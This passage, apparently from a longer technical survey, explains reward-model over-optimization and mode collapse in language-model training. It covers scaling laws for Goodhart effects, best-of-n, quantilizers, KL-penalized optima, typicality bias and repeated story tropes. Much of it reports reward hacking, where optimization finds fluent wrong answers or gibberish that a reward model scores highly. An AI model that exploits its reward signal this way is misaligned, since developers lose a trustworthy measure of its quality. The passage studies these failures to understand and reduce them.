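Gao and colleagues used this method, alongside reinforcement learning, in the experiment that later work takes as its starting point. Human ratings were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the humans and supplied the "gold" scores. Its judgements on pairs of answers trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimized against each proxy and watched the gold score, which rose at first and later fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for fitted constants, the gold score followed

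$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting level at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. If the peak came at n = 16, the whole gain would be gone by about n = 4,200. The researchers chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. They attribute the shortfall in a mainly to regressional Goodhart and the decline, b, mainly to extremal Goodhart, because regressional Goodhart with normal errors cannot make the curve turn down.

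Larger proxies and more preference data both improved the gold score, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a larger language model as for a smaller one. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve a similar effect, so the same divergence does not mean the same amount of optimization under both methods.

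DPO can also be over-optimized, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. A simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the score's rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

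Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far one can push a proxy that learned from M comparisons. In their theoretical model, the true values of answers are normally distributed. M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, and the best of m draws from a normal distribution is only about √(2 log m) standard deviations above average. A KL budget of K separately limits the gain to √(2K) standard deviations. The achievable gain therefore grows roughly as

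$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

Once K exceeds log M, where M is the number of comparisons, the comparisons contain too little information to justify moving further from the reference model. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about 40%.

The test used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and values of n up to 8,192. With noiseless labels, √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score. But log M explained nearly as much (99.0% against 99.2% for the smallest proxy), so the experiment is better evidence that the peak score grows slowly with M than that it grows as √(log M).

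### Fluent mistakes and high-scoring gibberish

All these experiments use a model in place of human judgement, and that model may make the same mistakes as the proxy. Using questions with known answers avoids this problem. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) used a reward model to choose among n answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%.

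At n = 512, the KL divergence is only 5.2 nats, and every candidate is an ordinary sample from the model. Few of the bad choices were bizarre. One problem asked for the difference in weight between two people's laundry, and the correct answer was 100 pounds. Of 1,000 answers, the reward model gave the highest score to one that worked through the problem in numbered steps and got 50 pounds.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare over-optimizing a proxy to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item. They prove that under best-of-n and some related methods, true reward either keeps moving in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. They say the result shows that hacking is inevitable, which is a bit strong because the result also allows steady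 improvement. It is useful in practice because it means there is at most one peak to look for.

Optimization can find much stranger failures when it does not have to start from ordinary samples. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) optimized meaningless text against a reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of such models. Answers by GPT-5 scored 17.5 on average, and the most successful kind of gibberish scored 43.8. All 800 samples of that kind scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Random gibberish averaged −3.4, so the reward model gives high scores to the particular gibberish that the optimization found, not to gibberish in general.

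This is consistent with the finding of light tails, which concerns how often high scores occur in text a model might write. A reference model would almost never write this gibberish, so a KL penalty in ordinary training should strongly discourage it. The penalty gives much less protection against the laundry answer, which the model wrote within its first 1,000 attempts. Developers who drop the penalty therefore lose protection mainly against strange failures like the gibberish.

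### Staying close to ordinary answers

Several remedies keep a model near its ordinary behaviour, which can suppress rare good answers along with exploits. For example, if a model gives a certain answer once in 1,000 samples and the proxy scores it above every other answer, that answer could be a brilliant idea or an exploit.

Early stopping means ending the optimization before the peak, for example by choosing a small n. Best-of-16 returns the rare answer 1.6% of the time, compared with 40% for best-of-512. These figures are the same whether the answer is brilliant or an exploit, so stopping early loses most of the good unusual answers along with the bad ones. Khalaf and colleagues' method for choosing the stopping point requires a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty worked like early stopping. It changed how far training went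 but not the gold score at a given divergence, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings.

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an alternative called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as choosing at random from the top n% of actions, where the actions come from a trusted distribution, such as what a person might do. A 0.1-quantilizer chooses from the top 10%, so no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. The expected harm is therefore at most ten times as high, even if the proxy is completely wrong about which actions are harmful. Best-of-10 satisfies the same bound, because it also makes no action more than ten times as likely, but a quantilizer achieves the highest expected proxy score that the bound allows.

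A 0.1-quantilizer would give the rare answer 1% of the time, again regardless of its quality. MIRI accepts that such agents find fewer extraordinary strategies and so bring less benefit as well as less risk. The bound also weakens quickly over repeated choices. If an agent quantilizes separately at each of ten steps, a particular sequence of actions can become ten billion times as likely. *When to use quantilization* concludes that the method is best only if some fairly common actions do substantially better than imitation. Otherwise plain imitation is usually better, so quantilizers are a poor way to find answers that are both rare and excellent.

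Yu and colleagues argue that limits on the whole distribution are too conservative, because they rule out better answers that are only slightly unusual. Their method, caution, adjusts the score of each answer instead. They train a small network on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal features. Its predictions are accurate for familiar kinds of answer but tend to be wrong for unfamiliar ones, so the size of the error indicates how atypical an answer is. The method subtracts a multiple of that error from the reward and picks the answer with the highest adjusted score. The wrong laundry answer dropped from first place to 996th out of 1,000.

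The table shows percent accuracy when choosing among 512 answers. MATH-500 is a set of harder mathematics problems. "Familiarity alone" means ignoring the reward and picking the most typical answer.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Reward model with caution | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Familiarity alone | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

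Caution clearly helps, but on the two harder tests, choosing the most familiar answer (last row) worked best, and using the reward model did worse than not using it. Familiarity probably helps here, as a low temperature does at chess, because there is one right answer and many ways to go wrong. Formatting may also explain part of the benefit, since typical answers included the required final line and the laundry answer did not.

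These tests provide little evidence about tasks where an unusual answer might be the best one. Under caution, an unfamiliar answer, whether brilliant or an exploit, wins only if its lead in reward is larger than its penalty. With jokes or poems, the method would probably favour the familiar ones, which could replace an over-optimization failure with a typical-output failure.

Improving the proxy avoids this trade-off, at least in principle. Developers can collect fresh comparisons on the model's current answers and retrain the reward model, so that its training data includes answers that used to be unfamiliar. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance d into k such rounds adds b·d·log k to the final gold score. Retraining does not address regressional Goodhart, and it relies on judges who can recognize good unusual answers.

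## Why training on rewards can make outputs more typical

Training a language model on rewards often makes it repeat one ordinary answer. One reason is that, with common settings, the exact solution to the KL-penalized objective is already concentrated on a few answers, so a model can lose variety by optimizing the objective well.

### The exact solution

Written out for a single prompt, the KL-penalized objective is

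$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\, r(y) - \beta \log \pi(y) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \,\big]$$

Now define a second distribution, π*, by multiplying each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β) and dividing by whatever total Z makes the results sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Taking logarithms shows that r(y) + β log π_ref(y) equals β log π*(y) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves

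$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Z does not depend on π, so the objective is highest when the KL divergence is zero, which happens at π = π*. In effect, training moves the model toward a target distribution that the developers fixed when they chose the reference model, the reward and β.

Z cancels when one compares two answers:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{r(A) - r(B)}{\beta}\right)$$

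If A scores 0.2 points higher than B, its odds against B rise by a factor of about 7 at β = 0.1 and about 485 million at β = 0.01. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) used this ratio in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* to examine whether the target distribution itself is varied. They conclude that with common settings it often is not, so more computing power, better data or a better algorithm would not help.

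### How a majority becomes near-unanimity

Suppose 80% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. The odds are 4 to 1, so a Bradley-Terry reward model that fits these raters exactly scores A higher by log 4, or about 1.39 points. In the ratio above, that lead becomes a factor of 4 to the power 1/β. Suppose also that the reference model gives both answers the same probability. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy then favours A by 4¹⁰ (about a million) to 1 and gives A 99.9999% of the time. At β = 1, the odds stay at 4 to 1, so it gives A 80% of the time, matching the raters.

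Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, state the general rule for two answers. If a share p of raters prefers an answer, then

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\; p^{1/\beta}$$

They put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' shares to between the 10th and 100th power. This is sharpening, and if the reference model gives every answer the same probability, β acts exactly like a temperature. At β = 0.1, training on a reward model that reflected the shares in the tax survey would raise the most common answer's share from 55% to 99.996%.

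Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse. With no penalty, even a 51% preference becomes 100%. With a moderate penalty (β = 0.1), a 51 to 49 split becomes only about 60 to 40, but at β = 0.01 it becomes 98 to 2. Slocum and colleagues give the example of two synonyms between which a rater has no strong preference, and say that the optimum would use one nearly all the time. At β = 0.1, that claim is too strong unless the raters lean noticeably one way. For example, a 55% preference would become 88%.

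Better reward models would not solve this problem, because Xiao and colleagues find that the amplification remains even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly. Setting β = 1 is not neutral either, because the reference model's bias carries over into the result. If the reference model already favoured A by 9 to 1, the 80% preference for A would raise the odds to 36 to 1, and A would appear 97% of the time. Xiao and colleagues also show that replacing the KL divergence with other measures from the same general family does not remove the bias.

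Whether amplification is a fault depends on why the raters disagree. Slocum and colleagues mention that raters disagree 37% of the time in one widely used preference dataset, and other researchers attribute much of that disagreement to random error. If 80% of raters choose the right answer to a sum, a model that gives it 99.9999% of the time improves on the raters, for the same reason that a low temperature improves a chess model. If the raters simply have different tastes, the same amplification almost eliminates a legitimate minority preference. The objective cannot distinguish the two cases because it depends only on the share p.

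### When raters prefer the familiar

Majority amplification explains why output narrows, but not why it should narrow towards familiar text. If 80% of raters preferred surreal jokes, training would produce almost nothing but surreal jokes. Zhang and colleagues supply a direction with the raters' preference for familiar text, which they call typicality bias. They write the reward as true quality plus a weight a times the logarithm of the answer's reference probability. Putting this into the exact solution gives

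$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1 + a/\beta}\; \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Any positive value of a therefore sharpens the reference distribution. Among equally good answers, only the exponent changes the relative odds. Suppose the reference model tells one joke 3% of the time and an equally funny one 1% of the time. If a equals β, the exponent is 2 and the odds between them rise from 3:1 to 9:1. A smaller β increases the odds of the more common joke even further.

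Zhang and colleagues estimated a from 6,874 pairs of answers in the HelpSteer dataset. Raters had given both answers in each pair the same score for correctness, and the researchers tested whether the more probable answer got the higher score for helpfulness. The fitted weight was 0.57 using probabilities from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07.

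These estimates don't fit directly into the formula, because the fit used each answer's average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Using them unconverted at β = 0.1 would give exponents of 6.7 and 7.5. For answers of 100 tokens, however, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of 0.0057 on the total, which gives an exponent of only about 1.06. Any exponent computed from these estimates is therefore only illustrative.

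When one answer in a pair was more typical by one standard deviation, its odds of being preferred rose by a factor of 1.42 to 1.47. If a reward model learned exactly that preference, the optimum at β = 0.1 would favour the more typical answer by an extra factor of 33 to 47. This matters a good deal when many jokes are about equally funny.

The evidence that this preference is a *bias* is weaker. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or organization, and clear prose may also be more predictable, so some of the estimated weight could reflect real quality. In that case, the effect on variety would be much the same, but a developer who removed the preference would lose something useful. Zhang and colleagues also checked four other preference datasets against five base models and found that the preferred answer was the more probable one 52% to 62% of the time. Those comparisons did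 not control for correctness, so they are weaker evidence of bias.

Many preference labels now come from models. If models that write predictable prose also reward it, each generation could produce more typical outputs than the last. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) finds that post-training makes a model's own writing more predictable but barely increases its preference for predictable writing when it acts as a judge. This is evidence against a strong feedback loop between writing and judging, though a judge could still have learned to prefer familiar text in pretraining.

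### Ties and small differences

Rewards computed by a program often tie, because every correct answer typically earns 1 and every wrong one 0. Suppose the reference model gives a correct answer A 30% of the time, another correct answer B 2% of the time, and wrong answers 68% of the time. At β = 0.1, the optimum almost eliminates the wrong answers and gives A about 94% and B about 6%. The odds between A and B are still 15 to 1, as in the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that changing β does not affect these odds.

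The paper counts a distribution as varied only if every high-reward answer has a high probability. This distribution fails that demanding standard, even though B has become three times as common and training removed only wrong answers. When rewards are exactly tied, the objective preserves whatever imbalance already exists, so "designed to mode collapse" is too strong a description.

The description suits small differences in reward better. Reward models score on a continuous scale, so two equally good answers will rarely get the same score. At β = 0.001, a value GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a reward 0.1 points higher makes one answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as another that was equally likely under the reference model. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the same formula that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer the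 reference model might give keeps a probability above zero. That is strictly true, but an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will never appear in practice.

A low β can also favour a rare answer that has a higher reward. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' examples, a familiar answer has a reward of 0.75, and a better answer, about one-seventh as likely under the reference model, has a reward of 1. The better answer is the more likely of the two in the optimum only when β is below about 0.13. Optimization therefore makes output more typical when the reward favours familiar answers or is nearly the same for all candidates, and can make it less typical when a rare answer has a clearly higher reward.

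### A feedback loop during training

The exact solution describes where training should end. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study how it gets there when the objective is simply average reward. In their idealized model, each outcome has one adjustable number that sets its probability, and training follows the gradient exactly. The odds between outcomes i and j then change according to

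$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i\, a_i - p_j\, a_j$$

where the advantage, a_i, is the outcome's reward minus the current average reward. (It has nothing to do with the typicality weight a.) Suppose correct answer A has a probability of 30%, correct answer B has 20%, and wrong answers have 50%. The average reward is 0.5, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.5. But A's term is 0.15 and B's is only 0.10, because the equation multiplies each advantage by the answer's current probability. A pulls ahead although B is just as good.

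Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable and that the odds diverge exponentially. Their equation supports a weaker conclusion in this example, because the advantage of a correct answer equals the share of wrong answers that remain, so the updates shrink as the model improves. The effect also depends on the update rule, although the paper describes it as independent of the algorithm. A rule that multiplied every probability by a factor depending only on the reward would keep the ratio of A's probability to B's the same.

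They also say that the result survives KL regularization. This is hard to reconcile with the exact solution, in which answers with equal rewards keep their relative odds from the reference model, so a KL penalty should resist the drift. Many recipes for training agents omit the penalty, which leaves nothing to resist it. Every mixture of the top-scoring answers then earns the same average reward, so the objective doesn't favor any of them, and small accidents of training can decide which one the model learns.

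The proposed correction divides each reward by how often that outcome appeared in the current group of samples. Sinha and colleagues added it to GRPO, a common algorithm that compares each answer with others to the same prompt. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarded regions, ordinary GRPO put most of its probability on one region despite a bonus for randomness, while the corrected version covered all four. The reported distance from the ideal distribution (the sum of absolute errors) fell from 0.028 to 0.003. In four dimensions it fell much less, from 0.00052 to 0.00037. *MIPS* (2026), a follow-up for larger outcome spaces, also finds that the original correction does little with 256 outcomes. The error score was 0.9955 for GRPO, about 0.90 with the correction and 0.18 or less with the new method.

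### Does real training reach the optimum?

The calculations with β assume that training reaches the optimum, but real training may stop far from it. Developers train for a limited number of steps, and the model cannot adjust its answers to each prompt separately because it uses the same weights for every prompt. Xiao and colleagues reply that stopping early cannot remove the bias, because the target remains biased. They are right about the target, but a model that has moved only part of the way towards 99.9999% may still give the minority answer quite often.

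Multiplying all rewards by ten changes the optimum exactly as dividing β by ten would. The 80-to-20 calculation assumes that the reward model's scores keep their original Bradley-Terry scale. An algorithm that rescales them changes the effective β, so values of β from different studies are not directly comparable.

GX-Chen and colleagues checked the formula in a toy model with 100 possible outputs, and it predicted the results well. When they trained a real language model, Qwen2.5-3B, its outputs became less varied than the formula predicted. They asked it for a random number that was either 1 or 2, and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the correct format. Under the formula, the odds between the two numbers should not have changed. But across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty collapsed onto a single number, usually 1, which the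 base model already favoured.

GX-Chen and colleagues present this result as support for their account, but the exact solution for ties does not predict it. A feedback loop like the one Sinha and colleagues describe fits the result better. The experiment is small and its task is artificial, but it shows that a model that misses the optimum can have less variety than the optimum would, as well as more.

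### Remedies as tests

If these explanations are right, changing the relevant part of the objective should bring variety back. Soft Preference Learning, the method of Slocum and colleagues, starts from the fact that a KL penalty does two jobs. It discourages text that the reference model finds unlikely, and it encourages variety by rewarding entropy. Ordinary training uses β for both. Soft Preference Learning keeps β for the first and gives entropy its own coefficient, α, which changes the optimum to

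$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\; p^{1/\alpha}$$

Setting α equal to β gives the ordinary result, and setting α to 1 weights each answer in proportion to the share of raters who prefer it. If β is 0.1 and both answers are equally likely under the reference model, raising α from 0.1 to 0.5 would reduce the share of outputs giving the answer that 80% of raters prefer from 99.9999% to 94%.

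Slocum and colleagues tested this on 7-billion-parameter Mistral models, using the DPO version of the method. They compared three measures of quality with three of diversity (distance between text embeddings, logical disagreement and variety of content). In all nine combinations, raising α gave a better trade-off than raising the temperature of an ordinary DPO model. On hard school mathematics problems with 128 attempts each, Soft Preference Learning beat ordinary DPO by 10%, and it needed 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. These results fit the idea that sharpening helps when the model's favoured method works and hurts when the problem needs a less common one.

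DPO also made the model overconfident on multiple-choice questions, as the formula predicts, and a higher α corrected this with little change in accuracy. But quality fell when α was too large, and the best settings lay between ordinary training and full proportionality. It is unclear from these results which kind of sharpening occurred, because the new optimum is the DPO optimum raised to the power β/α, so a larger α flattens the effects of majority amplification, typicality bias and small reward differences together.

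Xiao and colleagues propose a closely related remedy. They replace the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which removes the reference model's influence, and apply the bonus only to responses that resemble natural language. The KL divergence between the trained model and the preferences implied by the reward model fell by about 29% for Llama-2-7B (from 2.23 to 1.57) and 41% for OPT-1.3B (from 1.16 to 0.68). Because the method is designed to reduce this divergence, the result shows that the new objective is workable but is little evidence of whether users would prefer the model.

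Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), from GX-Chen and colleagues, is a more specific test, because it changes the rewards only of answers that pass a quality threshold. It picks the passing answer z that the reference model finds most likely and gives every other passing answer y the reward

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\big(\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$$

The bonus exactly cancels the reference model's preference. In the example with odds of 15 to 1, B would get an extra 0.27 points at β = 0.1, and the optimum would give A and B the same probability. In Zhang and colleagues' formula, MARA gives the reward a typicality weight of −β among good answers, so the exponent on the reference probability becomes zero.

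In the task with 1s and 2s, many MARA runs produced the two numbers about equally often and still learned the format. The results for open-ended chat were less clear. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on users' requests and counted how many distinct kinds of answer it gave in ten attempts. The count was 4.01 before training, 3.96 after GRPO and 3.88 after a similar algorithm called RLOO. With MARA, it was 4.14 using the usual KL penalty and 4.62 using the reversed divergence. The standard errors were about 0.25, so only the last figure stands out. GRPO and RLOO had also reduced the count very little, which left MARA little variety to restore. Measured by embedding distance, MARA's answers were no more varied than GRPO's.

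Verbalized sampling changes the prompt and leaves the training alone. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of asking for one joke. Zhang and colleagues reason that a collapsed model gives the most probable reply to whatever prompt it receives. The most probable reply to a request for one joke is a particular joke, while the most probable reply to a request for a distribution is a varied list, which may resemble what the model learned in pretraining. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states in this way, its stated probabilities came close to the states' frequencies in a large training corpus. Direct requests mostly returned a few states, such as California and Texas.

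In creative writing, verbalized sampling raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, measured by how much the answers' embeddings differed. Much of the gain came from asking for a list. Averaged across models, diversity for jokes was 30.0% with direct prompts, 58.8% when the prompt asked for several jokes, and 62.5% when it also asked for probabilities. For poems, the figures were 11.4%, 18.3% and 21.9%, so asking for probabilities accounted for a larger share of the gain.

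Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested the underlying idea independently. They told GPT-4o to choose between two options with probabilities of 70% and 30%, and it chose the 70% option in all 200 separate calls. When asked to describe the distribution in a single call, it gave 70% and 30%. The researchers measured error by total variation distance, which runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. Across five tasks, the average error was 0.03 for descriptions and at least 0.43 for repeated sampling with every wording they tried. Repeating a distribution given in the prompt is easy, but descriptions were also more accurate on survey questions, where the model had to supply the distribution itself.

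Raising the temperature would not have fixed the sampling. On some tasks the top option was more than a million times as likely as the next, which is about the optimal ratio when an 80% majority prefers the top option and β = 0.1. Restoring a 70-to-30 split would take a temperature near 17, but the software's maximum was 2.

These experiments suggest that much of the variety survives post-training and that the right prompt can recover it. They do not show that typicality bias caused the loss, and there is good evidence for other causes. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems at each training stage of Tulu 3, an openly documented model family. With direct prompts, diversity fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO, so about 70% of the drop came before any preference training. Jang and colleagues found a similar problem in a Mistral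 model whose developers describe supervised fine-tuning but no RLHF. Its average sampling error rose from 0.20 to 0.45. Reward training can therefore further narrow a model's outputs after it has already lost variety by learning to imitate example answers.

### What β does to both failures

The exact solution also shows how the penalty affects reward hacking, since an exploit is an answer that gets a higher reward than the others without deserving it. The table gives the optimal probabilities, in percent, for three prompts. In the first, the reference model produces two answers equally often, and 80% of raters prefer one of them. In the second, the reference model produces an exploit once in 1,000 attempts, and the exploit scores one point more than any other answer. In the third, the reference model is right 20% of the time, and right answers score one point more than wrong ones.

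| β | Majority answer | Exploit | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50 | 0.1 | 20 |
| 3 | 61 | 0.1 | 26 |
| 1 | 80 | 0.3 | 40 |
| 0.3 | 99 | 2.7 | 88 |
| 0.1 | 99.9999 | 96 | 99.98 |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 restores the raters' disagreement and nearly eliminates the exploit, so a developer can reduce amplification and hacking together. But the model also learns less, and it is right only 40% of the time (last column). A model that learns too little keeps the reference model's common mistakes, which are another kind of typical-output failure.

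No single value of β works well for all three prompts. At β = 0.3, the model has learned most of what it should and rarely uses the exploit, but it gives the answer preferred by an 80% majority 99% of the time. The penalty limits the exploit because the reference model seldom produces it. When the reference model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the penalty favors neither, so even a modest difference in reward makes one much more common than the other.

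A larger β is a limited remedy for both failures. Kwa and colleagues showed that it does not stop a model from exploiting heavy-tailed errors. And if supervised fine-tuning has already made the reference model repetitive, the stronger penalty keeps the trained model repetitive too.

This may explain why some developers have tried to increase variety by weakening the penalty. *SAGE* (2026), reviewing this work, reports that removing or relaxing the penalty can widen the range of problems a model solves in several attempts, but often leads to reward hacking or lower accuracy on a single attempt. In the formula, a lower β can make a rare answer more likely than the familiar ones if the rare answer earns a higher reward. This can widen the range of problems solved if the rare answer is correct, but it can also make a rare exploit more common.

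## Where repeated stories and stock phrases come from

People often explain bland machine prose as the average of human writing. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) give a version of this view in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*. They argue that models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, which favours dominant patterns of language. If machine prose is an average of human writing, models should use each word about as often as people do.

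Two other explanations predict different word frequencies. If training amplifies the patterns in a small set of preferred examples, a word can become very common because it appears more often than its alternatives in those examples, even if people rarely use it. If the rewards come from AI judges, the words that become more common should be those the judges score highly, which might be rare in both human writing and the examples.

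### Elias and the lighthouse

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gave four models five versions of the request "Write a story", running each version 1,000 times per model. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter Olmo reasoning model. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words: the names Elias, Mara and Elara, seven occupations, and "lighthouse". A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% of the stories and Elias in 26.5%. Claude gave 56% of its stories the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

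The researchers chose the 11 words after seeing the stories, to cover as many stories as possible, so the figure was bound to be high. The comparison with human writing is more informative. They counted the same words in 2,700 novels from 2007 to 2021 and in Olmo 3's published training data. The table gives occurrences per million words.

| Word | Novels | Web fiction in pretraining | Post-training stories | Olmo's own stories | All four models |
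|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 | 2,428 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 85 | 5,200 |
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 | 1,221 |
| keeper | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 | 714 | 1,495 |
| mayor | 28 | 16.1 | 27.4 | 272 | 198 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,959 | 3,005 |

"Elias" is about 900 times as frequent in the models' stories as in the novels, whereas averaging would give a ratio of about one. Amateur stories on Reddit had rates similar to the novels, so a preference for lighthouses among unpublished writers does not explain the models' output. Sharpening human fiction would not make "Elias" this common either, because sharpening favours names that are already popular, and "Elias" is not.

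The post-training stories come closer, but even there the words are uncommon. Only 3,053 of 78,958 stories (3.9%) contain any of the 11.

### How a few thousand stories could win

The share of stories with one of these words rises through the stages of post-training, from 3.0% in the supervised fine-tuning data to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. These counts are weak evidence that the later stages taught the pattern. For DPO, Hamilton and Mimno counted words only in the preferred answers. If Elara appears just as often in the rejected answers, DPO does not train the model to favour the name. In reinforcement learning, a model learns mainly from answers it writes itself, so the text in the dataset matters less. The supervised data also contains most of the stories with one of these words (2,092).

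The overall share of 3.9% may mislead in the other direction. Many of the post-training stories are fan fiction about characters from games, cartoons and Japanese media, and such stories seldom include Elias. Lighthouse stories could be much more common among answers to open requests such as "Write a story". A model given such a request would imitate that share, which Hamilton and Mimno do not report.

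They guess instead that training steers models towards the "safest" stories, since much of the rest contains copyrighted characters or adult content, but they did not test this. Going by the overall figures, avoiding such content could not be the only cause. A model that otherwise copied the proportions in the data would have to reject all but about 400 of the other 75,905 stories for the lighthouse kind to make up 88%.

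Sharpening could have a much larger effect with the same data, because it favors the most common name even if that name is rare. Suppose one name appears in 2% of the preferred stories and 98 other names appear in 1% each. Raising each share to the tenth power (the exponent applied to raters' preferences when β = 0.1) and rescaling the results to total 100% would give the first name 91%.

Sharpening should increase the leading name's rate by a larger factor than the others', and Olmo's figures match this in a rough check. Elara is 61 times as common in Olmo's own stories as in the post-training stories, Elias 17 times and Mara 4 times. A single exponent of about 2.7 reproduces all three increases to within a few percent. Three names are a very small sample, though, and the occupations do not fit. "Mayor" is nearly three times as common as "keeper" in the post-training stories, but Olmo writes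 "keeper" more often. Perhaps the lighthouse setting comes first in Olmo's stories and makes "keeper" more likely.

The other three models also have favourites. Gemini uses "Elias" more than 10,000 times per million words and Claude only 9 times, while GPT-5.4-Mini strongly prefers "Mara". The models seem to draw on a common stock of story elements but settle on different ones. Sharpening would also produce this pattern if the models started with slightly different preferences.

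### Stock phrases and slight preferences

Paech and colleagues found the same kind of excess in phrases. They generated 2,000 pieces of creative writing with each of several models and compared how often each pattern appeared there and in human text. In the output of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, "Elara" was 85,513 times as common as in human text, and "heart hammered ribs" was 1,192 times as common. The latter is a phrase like "his heart hammered against his ribs" with the small words removed. In some models, sentences of the form "It's not X, it's Y" were 6.3 times as common as in human writing.

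The ratios are enormous partly because the words are so rare in the comparison text. A word that a model uses 1,000 times per million has a ratio of 1,000 if people use it once per million, and 100,000 if they use it once per hundred million. Some of the excess also arises because the models were writing fiction, while the baseline for single words was a general frequency list. The ratio of 6.3 is much smaller, but it is for a construction that people do use, and a reader probably sees it more often than Elara.

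Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, used a better-matched baseline. They gave the first halves of 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020 to the base and instruction-tuned versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and compared the continuations with the real second halves. The instruction-tuned model used "nuanced" 51 times per million words, against 0.6 times for the base model. It used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and 813 of those were also more frequent than in the human-written halves. The excess therefore arises after pretraining, which is hard to explain if bland wording comes from imitating everybody, because models learn that imitation during pretraining.

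Juzek and Ward then asked whether human raters like such words. They recruited 400 people in countries like those where developers often hire raters, and showed them pairs of abstracts on the same topic, one with many of the overused words and one with few. They discarded nearly half of the responses as careless. Of the remaining 4,039 choices, 52.4% favoured the version with more of the words.

Most raters would not notice a preference that slight, but training can amplify it. In the exact solution for two equally likely answers, a 52.4% preference becomes 72% at β = 0.1 and 99.99% at β = 0.01. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the words, since the researchers picked pairs with large differences and the versions may have differed in other ways. The two Llama models differ in supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training. Still, the result shows that stock words don't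 require AI judges, since human raters with a mild preference may be enough.

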